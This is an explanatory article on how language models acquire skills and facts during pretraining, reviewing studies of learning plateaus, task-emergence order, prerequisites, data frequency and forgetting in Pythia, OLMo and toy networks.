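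The head's effect on the prediction grew much more slowly than its attention. Dahiya and Blondin measured how much the head's output directly lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 3,000, this direct effect had reached only 22% of its final value, compared with 91% for attention. At 410 million parameters, the direct effect was at 12% at the first checkpoint measured after the low point. Most of the direct effect came after the attention pattern had suddenly appeared, so a learning curve based on the effect would have a long upper tail, like the curves of the parity networks.

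### Growth or search

There are two ways to explain a long plateau that ends in a jump. In the multiplicative model, the right pattern is faintly present from the start and grows unnoticed. The companion article instead describes learning as a search in which each head has some chance of finding the right pattern, so models with more heads have more chances.

The article bases this partly on the sparsity experiment. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose 8, and parities of about half the bits were the hardest. Growth can explain at least part of this result, because a head with even attention already has the right pattern for a parity of all 16 bits. The effect of context length is ambiguous too. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that attending to a few tokens among many is especially likely to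 be learned abruptly. Zucchet and colleagues also find that learning takes longer as sequences get longer. This can happen without any search, because if attention starts even, each relevant token contributes less in a longer text, and the signal that strengthens the pattern is weaker.

Other observations would separate the two accounts better.

| Observation | Gradual growth | Search with a constant chance of success |
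|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and attention scores before the jump | Rise steadily | Stay flat |
| Take-off times across seeds | Depend on starting strength | Vary about as much as their mean |
| Training restarted just before the jump with new data orders | All copies jump at about the same step | Copies jump at scattered steps |
| 16 times as many heads | Slightly earlier take-off | Take-off about 16 times earlier |

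The last row assumes that the heads' starting strengths follow a bell curve. The strongest of 384 heads then starts only about 1.5 times as strong as the strongest of 24. For a skill that starts near a thousandth of its final strength, this difference makes take-off about 6% earlier with two factors and 14% earlier with three.

With three factors, a start ten times smaller more than doubles the half-time, so growth could produce a wide spread of take-off times. This makes the spread less decisive than it looks. Checking for steady progress before the jump is more promising, but it requires log-odds, because a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on an ordinary graph. It also requires closely spaced checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin retrained a 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps around the dip. The files are public on Hugging Face as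 *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*.

Existing models allow a rough check of whether the number of heads explains why larger models learn sooner. According to a copy of Pythia's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the 14-million-parameter model has 24 heads, and the 31- and 70-million-parameter models have 48 each. If the 70-million-parameter runs learn to copy earlier than the 31-million-parameter ones, the number of heads can't be the reason. The 1-billion-parameter model has 128 heads, a third as many as the 410-million-parameter model, but Dahiya and Blondin found that its name-tracking accuracy was lowest at step 1,000, compared with step 2,000 for the smaller model. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, this is only weak evidence that something besides the number of heads speeds up learning in larger models.

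The basic multiplicative model predicts no advantage for larger models, and in Pythia it predicts a delay. Yet larger Pythia models learn copying sooner, at least up to 410 million parameters. This advantage may not continue at larger sizes. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned name tracking fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. The largest models' lower learning rates may be part of the reason. Training several sizes at the same learning rate would show how much of the pattern is due to size.

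## Ninety-one small tasks across ten models

Pythia runs learn to copy at widely different steps, but they could still learn their skills in much the same order, for example copying before translation and translation before arithmetic. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues looked for such an order across many skills and several model families.

They assembled 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple operations. Each prompt demonstrates the task with solved examples, and a response counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected answer.

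| Type of task | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| String operation | b | B |
| Word form | run | running |
| Translation | hello | bonjour |
| World knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Reading | "John gave 5 apples to Mary on Tuesday." How many apples? | 5 |
| Composite: word form, then capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Composite: translation, then reversal | hola | olleh |

The method description lists nine models: OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, OLMo-3 with 7 billion, Amber, Crystal, and Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion. The main results table adds a tenth, Pythia with 2.8 billion.

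All the models learned to copy and to answer simple pronoun questions early. Changing a letter's case came next, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The models learned harder reasoning tasks and many of the composite tasks last or not at all.

### Thresholds instead of curves

Liu and colleagues dated each task by the first checkpoint that scored above a threshold. They did not fit a logistic or other function to the curves, because they wanted to know the order in which models learned the tasks rather than how sharply scores rose on each one, and because many curves were noisy or irregular.

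The checkpoints would have made fitting difficult anyway. The team used about 20 per model from the first trillion tokens of training. If evenly spaced, they are 50 billion tokens apart, or 15 billion for Pythia, which stops at 300 billion. In the earlier multiplicative example, the rise from 10% to 90% runs from 0.68 to 1.32 times the half-time. With checkpoints every 50 billion tokens, a skill with a half-time of 50 billion tokens would have one checkpoint during that rise, and a skill with a half-time of 500 billion would have seven. The team's data can therefore test for an S-shape only in skills that models learn late.

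The study doesn't sort the task families by curve shape, but it reports that composites involving reversed words mostly stayed at zero and that the largest OLMo-2 and Pythia models had some instabilities. It also notes that the same task emerges at different times in different models, but doesn't summarise how the timing shifts between the 1-billion and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. The team's *elemental tasks* page on Hugging Face lists a data set called "model-trajectories", which would be the natural place to start investigating both the shapes and the timing.

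Liu and colleagues compared the order of the tasks between each pair of models using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| A task counts as learned at | Models | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 10 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% correct | 9 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% correct, three checkpoints in a row | 9 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
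| 50% of the model's own best score | 9 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The third row checks for lucky passes, which are more likely on short tests. Three logic tasks have only 12 questions each. If the questions are yes-or-no, a model that guesses has a 1.9% chance of getting at least 10 right, so it has a 32% chance of reaching the 80% threshold at least once in 20 independent attempts. Requiring three passes in a row hardly lowers the correlation, so lucky scores don't explain the agreement.

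### Shared failures

Another problem is that Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learns in one group at the end of its list. If two models fail on the same tasks, their lists match for that whole group, even if the models learned the other tasks in completely different orders.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that both models fail on the same share u of the tasks, and that the order of the remaining tasks has a correlation of r. For a long list, the overall correlation is

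ρ = (3u + r(1 − u)²) / (3u + (1 − u)²)

| Tasks that neither model learns | Overall correlation if the rest are in random order | Correlation among the rest that gives 0.81 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.18 |

If half the tasks were beyond both models, the correlation would be 0.86 with no agreement at all about the order of the others.

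The true share depends on the pair of models. Twelve of the 38 composites end by spelling a word backwards. Models mostly scored zero on these, which alone make up 13% of the tasks. For weak models the share is probably much higher. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English under four conditions. Only 17 tasks from a 130-task version of the same suite reached 80% under any condition.

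The pattern of correlations also looks like what shared failures would produce. The smallest OLMo-2 agrees better with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia (0.92) than with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 (0.72), although the two OLMo-2 models share a data mix and a tokenizer. The 13-billion model in turn agrees closely with OLMo-3 (0.93). Models of similar ability agree best, and they are also the ones most likely to fail on the same tasks. (The order itself might depend on model size, which would produce the same pattern.)

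The agreement across models about which tasks are hardest is still a real finding, but it only concerns which tasks models learn at all. A theory of take-off times depends on the order in which models learn the other tasks.

The much lower correlations for relative thresholds have two explanations. Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach 80% of its own best score early without doing the task well. The other explanation is that a relative threshold removes most of the group at the end of the list, because even a task the model barely learns gets a date. If a model's best score is 5%, its date is when it passes 4%, which is mostly noise. Absolute thresholds therefore exaggerate how much models agree about learned skills, and relative thresholds understate it. The true correlation is probably between 0.5 and 0.8, and recalculating it using only tasks that both models learn would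 narrow that range.

### Composites and their parts

Liu and colleagues also examined whether models learn a composite task's components before the composite itself. They report that the composite emerged no earlier than either component in 54 of 76 cases. It emerged before one component in 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, and before both in three, which they call strong inversions.

The paper doesn't explain the total of 76, which is twice the number of composites it lists. If each case is one composite with two components, and the three tasks emerged in random order, each of the three outcomes would occur about 25 times, far more than the three strong inversions reported.

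Shared failures affect this result too, because a composite that never emerges counts as "no earlier" than its components. If the twelve reversal composites make up the same share of the 76 cases as of the 38 tasks, they account for 24 of the 54 cases in the expected order. Without them, the expected order is still clearly the most common, with 30 cases compared with 19 weak inversions and 3 strong ones. Chance would give about 17 of each.

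The expected order might be common simply because errors compound, though. Suppose a model turns "run" into "running" correctly 85% of the time and capitalizes words correctly 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets "RUNNING" right 72% of the time. Both components have passed the 80% threshold and the composite hasn't, even though the model only needs to do each component more reliably. The expected order therefore doesn't show that a model has to learn the components before it can learn the composite.

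The inversions are more informative, because a model that works through the parts in order should never produce them. All three strong inversions involve the first-letter task. In its simple form, that task takes a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree", answer "t"), while the composites take a single word, which may be easier. Other composites have shortcuts. A model can find the last letter of "Afghanistan" spelled backwards, "A", without reversing anything. It can also find the first letter of the Spanish for "hello" without translating, because the word starts with "h" in both languages. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, not how a model solves them.

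### Predicting a curve from activations

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of a composite task from the way a model represents it internally. The idea is that tasks with similar representations should have similar learning curves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for a task and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt, where the answer begins, and average them. This gives one vector for the task. For most of the models, the team used the full activations at a single layer.
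3. Measure how close the held-out composite's vector is to the vectors of the other tasks.
4. Use these similarities to give each of the other tasks a weight (by kernel ridge regression), and predict the composite's accuracy at each checkpoint as the weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies.

The weights are the same at every checkpoint, so the predicted curve is a fixed mixture of other tasks' curves. The team tested this on 26 composites, after discarding tasks whose curves were nearly flat.

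The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the models, and the average error from 7 to 20 percentage points. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high even when the predicted accuracies are far off. A prediction of exactly half the true accuracy at every checkpoint would have an R² of 1. The smallest Pythia had an R² of 0.68 but the largest error, 19.5 points. Most learning curves go up, so even the average curve of all the other tasks would correlate well with many of them. Without a comparison to that average curve, it is hard to tell how much the representations contribute.

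Some of the successful predictions were also easier than they look. The prediction for translating French into English capitals had an R² of 0.99 and an error of 1.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but the other tasks include a similar one, translating Spanish into English capitals. The prediction for translating English into French capitals was worse, with an R² of 0.51.

When the team allowed only simple tasks in the mixture, the average error rose by 13.5 points, while the average R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. Simple tasks seem to predict roughly when a model improves on a composite task, but not how accurate it eventually becomes. This would be expected if composite tasks depend on the same operations as simple ones and the model loses accuracy at each step.

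The method can't forecast a skill that a model lacks, because making a task's vector requires correct answers from the model. Its results are better read as evidence that related skills develop in related ways during training.

### What a prerequisite does to a curve

The multiplicative model assumes that skills are independent, and a true prerequisite breaks that assumption. Suppose that a composite c can learn from its examples only to the extent that a component A is already in place. With S = 1, a simple way to write this is

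dR_c/dt = 2ηp_c · R_A · R_c(1 − R_c)

Because of the new factor R_A, the composite hardly grows while the component is weak, however often the composite appears in the training data. The table uses the earlier example's learning rate of 0.05 and starting strength of 0.001, with a rare component and a common composite.

| | Component, p = 0.01 | Composite, p = 0.1, independent | Composite, p = 0.1, needs the component |
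|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of full strength | step 4,710 | step 471 | step 6,401 |
| Half-time | step 6,907 | step 691 | step 6,904 |
| 90% of full strength | step 9,104 | step 910 | step 7,304 |
| Width / half-time | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The prerequisite delays the composite skill tenfold, so the composite's own frequency no longer predicts when it takes off. The prerequisite also changes the shape of the learning curve. The composite takes off as late as its rare component, then rises from 10% to 90% in about 900 steps, which is twice as long as an independent skill of the same frequency needs but only a fifth as long as the component takes. To rise this sharply this late, an independent two-factor skill would have to start at about one 400-trillionth of its final strength, while the composite can start at a thousandth.

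This gives another possible explanation for the late jumps in copying, which needs two attention heads in sequence. A steep curve might mean a tiny starting strength, more than two factors, or a common skill that was waiting for a rarer one. (If the finished composite also runs through the component, its accuracy can't outpace the component's, and the top of the curve will be slower than in the table.)

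### Demand divided by complexity

Minniti and colleagues put prerequisites into the theory itself. Take a skill that a network hasn't yet learned. Let p be the share of examples that need it, which they call its demand. Let s be the average progress that one such example provides, and d the total progress needed. Each training step then contributes about ηps, and the time to learn the skill is

T = d / (ηps) = κ / (ηp), where κ = d/s

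They call κ the conditional complexity because it depends on what the network can already do. A network that has learned to square numbers can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, but learning x⁸ from scratch is much harder. The network next learns the accessible skill with the highest ratio p/κ.

The half-time in the multiplicative model has the same form, with κ = ln(S/R₀ − 1)/(2S), which depends only on the skill's own starting and final strength. Minniti and colleagues let κ also depend on every other skill. To do this, they assume that the network acquires each skill suddenly, so their formula gives the time of a rise but not its shape.

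To test the theory, the team arranged parity tasks in a tree. A parent task asks for the parity of two bits. A child task takes the parity of two other bits and combines it with the parent's answer, returning 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network can learn the child task by building on the parent or directly from the bits. The team trained on a two-level tree with three random seeds and varied only how often the child tasks appeared.

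| Frequency of child relative to parent | Child learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

Networks normally learn parts before wholes, but this order reverses when the wholes are common enough. By the formula, a network learns the child first if the child's advantage in frequency exceeds its disadvantage in complexity. For most pairs, learning the child directly must therefore be two to five times as hard as learning the parent.

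In a deeper tree with 60 tasks, learning time was proportional to p^(−0.98), so a task ten times rarer would take almost ten times as long to learn. This exponent is very close to the multiplicative prediction of −1, and closer than the −0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured. Each extra level of depth added only about 14% to the learning time, so a task three levels down would take about 1.5 times as long as an equally common task at the top. Minniti and colleagues regard this as evidence that depth slows learning mildly, not that tasks have strict prerequisites.

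Frequency predicted the learning order less closely in the earlier experiment with 64 separate parities. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80 in the original run, −0.77 and −0.71 with two new seeds, and −0.71 and −0.63 when the team reassigned the frequencies to different tasks, so the imperfect fit did not come from one unusual run.

In the staircase curve described earlier, where the loss fell in two stages, the network learned the task's private parity by step 750 and the shared one only by step 12,550. Accuracy would not show the first fall. Before the network has learned either parity, it does best by always answering 1, which is right 75% of the time. Once it has learned the private parity, it can determine the answer in half of the cases and must guess in the rest, so its accuracy is still 75%. Exact-match scoring in the 91-task study has the same weakness.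 A model that has learned to write "running" but not yet "RUNNING" scores zero on the composite, just like a model that has learned neither. Composites might therefore have staircase curves that only a graded measure would reveal.

The theory also suggests why so many language models might learn skills in a similar order. If web texts contain the same skills in roughly similar proportions, demand for each skill will be similar across models. The orders for Amber and Crystal have a correlation of 0.87, although Crystal's training data includes far more program code. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill occurs in the training data, so their results can't show whether frequency, complexity or prerequisites set the order. Changing the training data would be a better test.

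### Logic before language

Cheng and colleagues changed what a model learned before it saw any English. They wrote out 247 rules of inference, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and chained them into formal derivations. They first trained a small transformer to predict the next line of these derivations, over about 2.6 billion tokens. They then replaced the parts tied to the logical vocabulary, kept the rest, and trained the model on 100 billion tokens of English. For comparison, they trained one model on English from random parameters and two others that had first learned from different symbolic data, either nested brackets or procedures such as sorting.

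At the end, the model that began with logic averaged 87.4% on the 17 tasks, compared with 80.3% after brackets, 77.3% with no preparation and 76.8% after procedures. On ordinary text, its perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal, was only 1% lower than that of the model with no preparation, so the average loss again did not reflect the much larger differences in skills.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the logic model reached an average of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the unprepared model. The unprepared model finished at 77.3%, so if it ever reached 80%, its score must have fallen afterwards. Any estimate of when it reached 80% is not very precise because the curve is so unsteady.

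Preparation could make a model learn tasks sooner without changing their order, and it's unclear from these runs whether the order changed. The rank correlation between the logic model and the unprepared one was 0.80, which suggests a similar order, but with only 14 tasks the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The lowest correlation, 0.56, was between the logic and bracket models, and the highest, 0.90, was between the logic and procedure models. Each condition had only one full-length run, and two unprepared runs with different seeds might differ just as much.

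The experiment is also a limited test of demand, because all four conditions used the same English text. In the multiplicative formula, preparation would change the starting strength R₀, not the frequency p. If preparation raised every skill's starting strength from a thousandth to a hundredth of its final level, each half-time would fall by a third and the order would stay the same. The order would change only if preparation helped some skills much more than others. Testing demand in a language model would mean adding examples of a composite to the English text until they outnumbered examples of its components, as Minniti and colleagues did with parities.

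### Phases shared across architectures

The evidence for a common sequence is stronger for word predictions in general than for individual tasks. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they measured how closely its log-probabilities for words in unseen sentences matched those of n-gram models, which predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words.

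Every model went through the phases that Chang and colleagues had found in GPT-2, from word frequencies to word pairs to longer sequences, including Mamba and RWKV models, which process text without a transformer's attention. The team trained each architecture from six random seeds on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, the correlation between any two of these models' predictions was at least 0.93. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it together explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities.

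The agreement is this high partly because of how it is measured. Word frequencies span several orders of magnitude, so any two models that have learned them will have strongly correlated log-probabilities, even if they differ on everything else. A task such as naming a country's currency contributes almost nothing to the correlation.

The two kinds of study also cover different parts of training. Michaelov and colleagues trained their own models for about 2 billion tokens, stopping before the second of the evenly spaced checkpoints in the 91-task study. Agreement about n-grams early in training therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about translation or arithmetic several hundred billion tokens later.

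A frequency account predicts the order of the phases, because any particular sequence of five words is rarer than the words in it. But the match with simpler statistics got worse again in all the models, most strongly in the larger ones. The multiplicative model doesn't predict this, because its skills never weaken.

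## Rare facts and rare tasks inserted into training

A published checkpoint series can show when a model learned something, but not when it would have learned it with half as many examples in the training text. To measure the effect of frequency, researchers insert invented material into the text and choose how often it appears.

### Ten exposures to the same fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training first-generation OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They added 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared once, a third ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and a third ten times in different wordings. Each exposure took up part of one sequence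 in a batch of 2,048. At every step, the team measured the log-probability of the last few words of test sentences about the passages.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell. It peaked up to 50 steps after the exposure, because the optimiser spreads the effect of each batch over the following steps. The first exposure produced the largest jump, and the later jumps were all about the same size.

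The multiplicative model predicts growing jumps for a skill that starts out weak. Equal jumps look more like the linear model, or like Frank's accumulator for words. But the multiplicative model also predicts growth without a slow phase if one of its factors is already large. A language model that has read 170 billion tokens can presumably look up facts about a named entity already, so it may only have to store the new one. This would also explain why the jumps were no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, even at the same learning rate.

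### How fast the gain fades

Chang, Park and colleagues tracked the passages for another 1,500 steps without showing them to the model again. The remaining share of the total gain fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table gives the fits for passages repeated word for word, starting from the checkpoints at 500 billion tokens. The third column is calculated from the other two.

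| Parameters, sequences per batch | Share lost per tenfold increase in steps | Share left after 1,000 steps | Line reaches zero after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 2,048 | 0.25 | 35% | 105 billion tokens (25,000 steps) |
| 7 billion, 128 | 0.31 | 32% | 2.8 billion tokens (11,000 steps) |
| 1 billion, 2,048 | 0.24 | 23% | 40 billion tokens (9,500 steps) |

Chang, Park and colleagues conclude that large batches protect against forgetting. The difference is 37-fold when measured in tokens but only a little over twofold when measured in steps, so most of the protection comes from fitting more text into each update.

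They also propose a learnability threshold. If the gap between a fact's appearances is longer than the point where the line reaches zero, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long it trains. The idea is important, but these data don't establish it. The zero point for the larger model lies about 16 times beyond the last measurement, and any straight line that slopes down reaches zero eventually. If the curve flattened out instead, the model would keep a little of each gain and would still learn rare facts, only later.

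### A plateau shared by every fact

A model that starts from random parameters learns facts differently. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers only on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and city. The test sentences described each person in wordings the model had not seen for that person, so remembering exact sentences was not enough.

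The models quickly learned how common each answer was overall. Their loss then stayed at the level those frequencies allow until they began to connect names with answers, much like the plateau at a word's base rate. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so this is close to the 1/p law of the multiplicative model.

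However, the plateau occurs because the models must first learn to attend to names, which they need to do to recall any of the facts. When the team trained new models from scratch but replaced their attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the model attended to the words that identify the type of answer and neglected the name.

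Sharing a prerequisite in this way can help a model learn rare facts. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter, because the frequent people were enough to train the attention pattern. The plateau was shortest when a person's frequency was proportional to their rank raised to a power between −0.6 and −0.8. After the plateau, an even distribution worked better, because the rare people lowered the average. Starting with a subset of people and then adding the rest gave both a shorter plateau and better learning after it.

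Zucchet and colleagues also observed forgetting. When they continued training on new people only, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, though the attention patterns hardly changed. A small network without attention forgot old facts in much the same way, which suggests that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately.

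### Facts that occur naturally

Frequency also strongly affects how well models recall real facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares recall at six OLMo checkpoints with the logarithm of how often each fact occurs in the training text. Early in training, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this relationship grew stronger later. If the model only needed more time to learn rare facts, the relationship should eventually weaken as it learns them, but training may end before that happens.

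*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measures how well a simple linear map captures a relation inside a model, such as the one between countries and their currencies. The map's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occur together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first name alone and 0.59 for the second. Above a certain number of joint occurrences, the map was nearly perfect regardless of the training step. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo needed far fewer joint occurrences to reach that level than the 1-billion-parameter one.

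### Biographies that compete with web text

The near-proportional plateau appeared in models trained only on biographies. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, got a different result when they trained Pythia-style models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of this kind. They varied the share of biographies, r.

With 320,000 people and 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to r = 0.25 and improved steadily only above 0.3. With 1.28 million people and 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero up to r = 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4. Longer training barely helped. At r = 0.2, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and memorized almost none of them.

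The team also measured how many steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Above r = 0.4, this number was proportional to 1/r, as the multiplicative model predicts. Below 0.4, it rose much faster as r fell. At r = 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times the steps predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares, and more than twice the steps predicted by an exponential fit.

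Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model minimizes its loss by filling that capacity with whatever reduces loss most per unit stored. If the biographies are too rare, storing web text reduces loss more. The biographies all reduce loss by about the same amount, so they become worth storing at almost the same point, which would produce the jump. In their theory, the critical share falls as a power of model size. The theory also implies that a model may learn more facts when trained on fewer, since each one then appears more often. In their experiments, randomly discarding some of the biographies did increase the number that the model remembered.

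### Utility and critical width

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, apply similar reasoning to tasks and add an account of how training loses the rare ones. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Unlimited data removes only the last term of the loss formula. With the exponents they quote, 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β, a model about four times larger, trained with the best split of compute, would have a lower loss than the small model could ever reach. This assumes that the formula still holds for extremely long training, which they acknowledge it may not. The comparison raises the question of what the larger model has learned that the smaller one can't.

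To find out, they studied linear networks in which many tasks share a layer of N units. Each task has several features, and a feature's strength is the amount of the task's squared error that it removes. Its utility is

utility = task frequency × feature strength

Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. The table shows an example with three tasks whose features have strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9.

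| Task | Frequency | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.078 |
| B | 20% | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| C | 10% | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

A network of width 3 learns the first feature of task A, the first of task B and the second of A. It learns nothing of task C, whose critical width is 4, although one unit would be enough to start learning C if it were the only task. Nam and colleagues' multilinear model also leaves out the rarest skills when it is too small, but in that model the modeller chooses which skills to include. In this network the tasks compete for units, and a strong feature of a rare task can be learned in place of a weak feature of a common one.

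The predictions matched the simulation results well. In a mixture of 32 tasks with one feature each, networks of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. When tasks differed in complexity, utility still gave the right order, but frequency alone did not. Training ten times longer, for a million steps in total, did not help with the tasks the networks had failed to learn.

The theory also explains why common tasks eventually stop interfering with rare ones. A common task changes the network only through the part of the task the network hasn't yet learned, and the size of its gradient is at most proportional to the square root of that unlearned part. Reducing the unlearned part to a hundredth of its size therefore lowers the limit on the gradient to a tenth. A wide network can reduce it that far, but a narrow one always has some common features left to learn, and their gradients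 keep changing its units.

In the simplest case, the model uses a single unit for both a common task and a rare one. Training on an example of the rare task turns the unit slightly towards that task. After G steps on the common task with learning rate η, only a fraction e^(−2ηG) of that turn remains.

### Comparison and addition in OLMo

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models of five sizes, labelled 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, or about 50,000 steps. Unlike the Pythia models, all sizes had the same learning rate, so differences in learning rate don't confound comparisons between sizes.

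They inserted two tasks that ordinary text doesn't contain. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example has two of these tokens and a third that shows whether the first number is smaller. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model that only memorised its examples would fail the test.

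Examples appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes heat maps in which almost all the successful runs are larger models at higher frequencies. On addition, some models first memorised the training pairs and much later began to answer new pairs correctly, a delay known as grokking. This happened only in the larger models at higher frequencies.

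To check whether larger models simply learn everything faster, Huang and colleagues compared models when they had the same loss on ordinary text. The second and third columns of the table follow from the set-up of the comparison task.

| Examples per batch | Total in 50,000 steps | Times each training pair appears | Task loss at equal loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 1,000 | About the same for all sizes |
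| 10 | 500,000 | 100 | About the same for all sizes |
| 1 | 50,000 | 10 | Lower in larger models; smaller ones level off one after another |

Model size seems to affect only the speed of learning at 10 or more examples per batch. At one per batch, the small models follow the large ones for a while and then stop improving, each at a different loss. This is the clearest departure from the logistic prediction that a rare skill takes longer to learn but reaches the same final strength. It is less certain that the small models would stay at these losses indefinitely, because only the linear networks ran for a million steps.

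The large models had also learned the rule behind the comparison task. Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer's activations that encodes the hidden order of the tokens. When they swapped the value along this direction between two examples, in 96% of cases the model's answer changed as the rule requires.

### A ceiling instead of a take-off

A simple calculation shows how forgetting can stop a skill from developing. Suppose that each exposure adds 1 unit to a task's strength, and that the model needs 10 units to answer correctly. Between exposures, other text erodes the strength at a rate d per step. If the exposures are G steps apart, a fraction ρ = e^(−dG) survives each gap. The strength just after the n-th exposure is

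1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1) = (1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ)

This cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ). The next table compares a narrow model with a wide one that forgets a tenth as fast. The narrow model has d = 0.002, the value for the single unit above at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Steps between exposures | Narrow model's ceiling | Narrow model reaches 10 units | Wide model's ceiling | Wide model reaches 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
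| 10 | 50.5 | At the 12th exposure | 500 | At the 11th exposure |
| 100 | 5.5 | Never | 50.5 | At the 12th exposure |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | Never | 5.5 | Never |

The narrow model learns the task after twelve exposures when they come every 10 steps, but forgetting keeps it from learning the task even after twelve thousand when they come every 100. Without forgetting, every entry would be the 10th exposure, and a rarer task would only take more steps to reach it.

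The learning curve has no take-off either, because the strength rises fastest at the first exposure and then more and more slowly towards its ceiling. A test that counts only correct answers would show a flat line at zero, which looks the same as the long plateau before a late take-off. Log-probabilities would distinguish the two cases, as they did for the facts about Mars.

The fading in those experiments was logarithmic rather than exponential, but it can also produce a ceiling. If each exposure faded separately along the fitted line, only those from the last 25,000 steps would still contribute in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the strength would level off at a value roughly proportional to the fact's frequency.

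### The same total, spaced differently

Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the rare examples while keeping their total number the same. In the OLMo models, they inserted N comparison examples at once every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. Short gaps gave almost the same loss as one example per batch, but long gaps gave a higher loss. In the linear networks, the longest gap was 1,280 steps, followed by a batch of 512 in which about 390 examples came from the rare task. Longer gaps reduced how much the networks learned in the end at every width, and the reduction was largest in the narrow networks.

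This result also requires that examples arriving together add less strength than the same number spread out. Forgetting alone wouldn't lower the average. In the calculation above, if 100 examples in one batch added 100 units, the strength would swing more widely, but its average over a cycle would be the same for every gap.

Adam's rescaling has this effect on parameters that only the rare task uses. With typical settings (averaging constants of 0.9 for the gradient and 0.95 for its square), a steady gradient moves such a parameter by about 100 times the learning rate over 100 steps. If the same total gradient arrives in only one of those steps, the parameter moves by about 6 times the learning rate. Long gaps between examples of the task would therefore slow learning even if the model forgot nothing.

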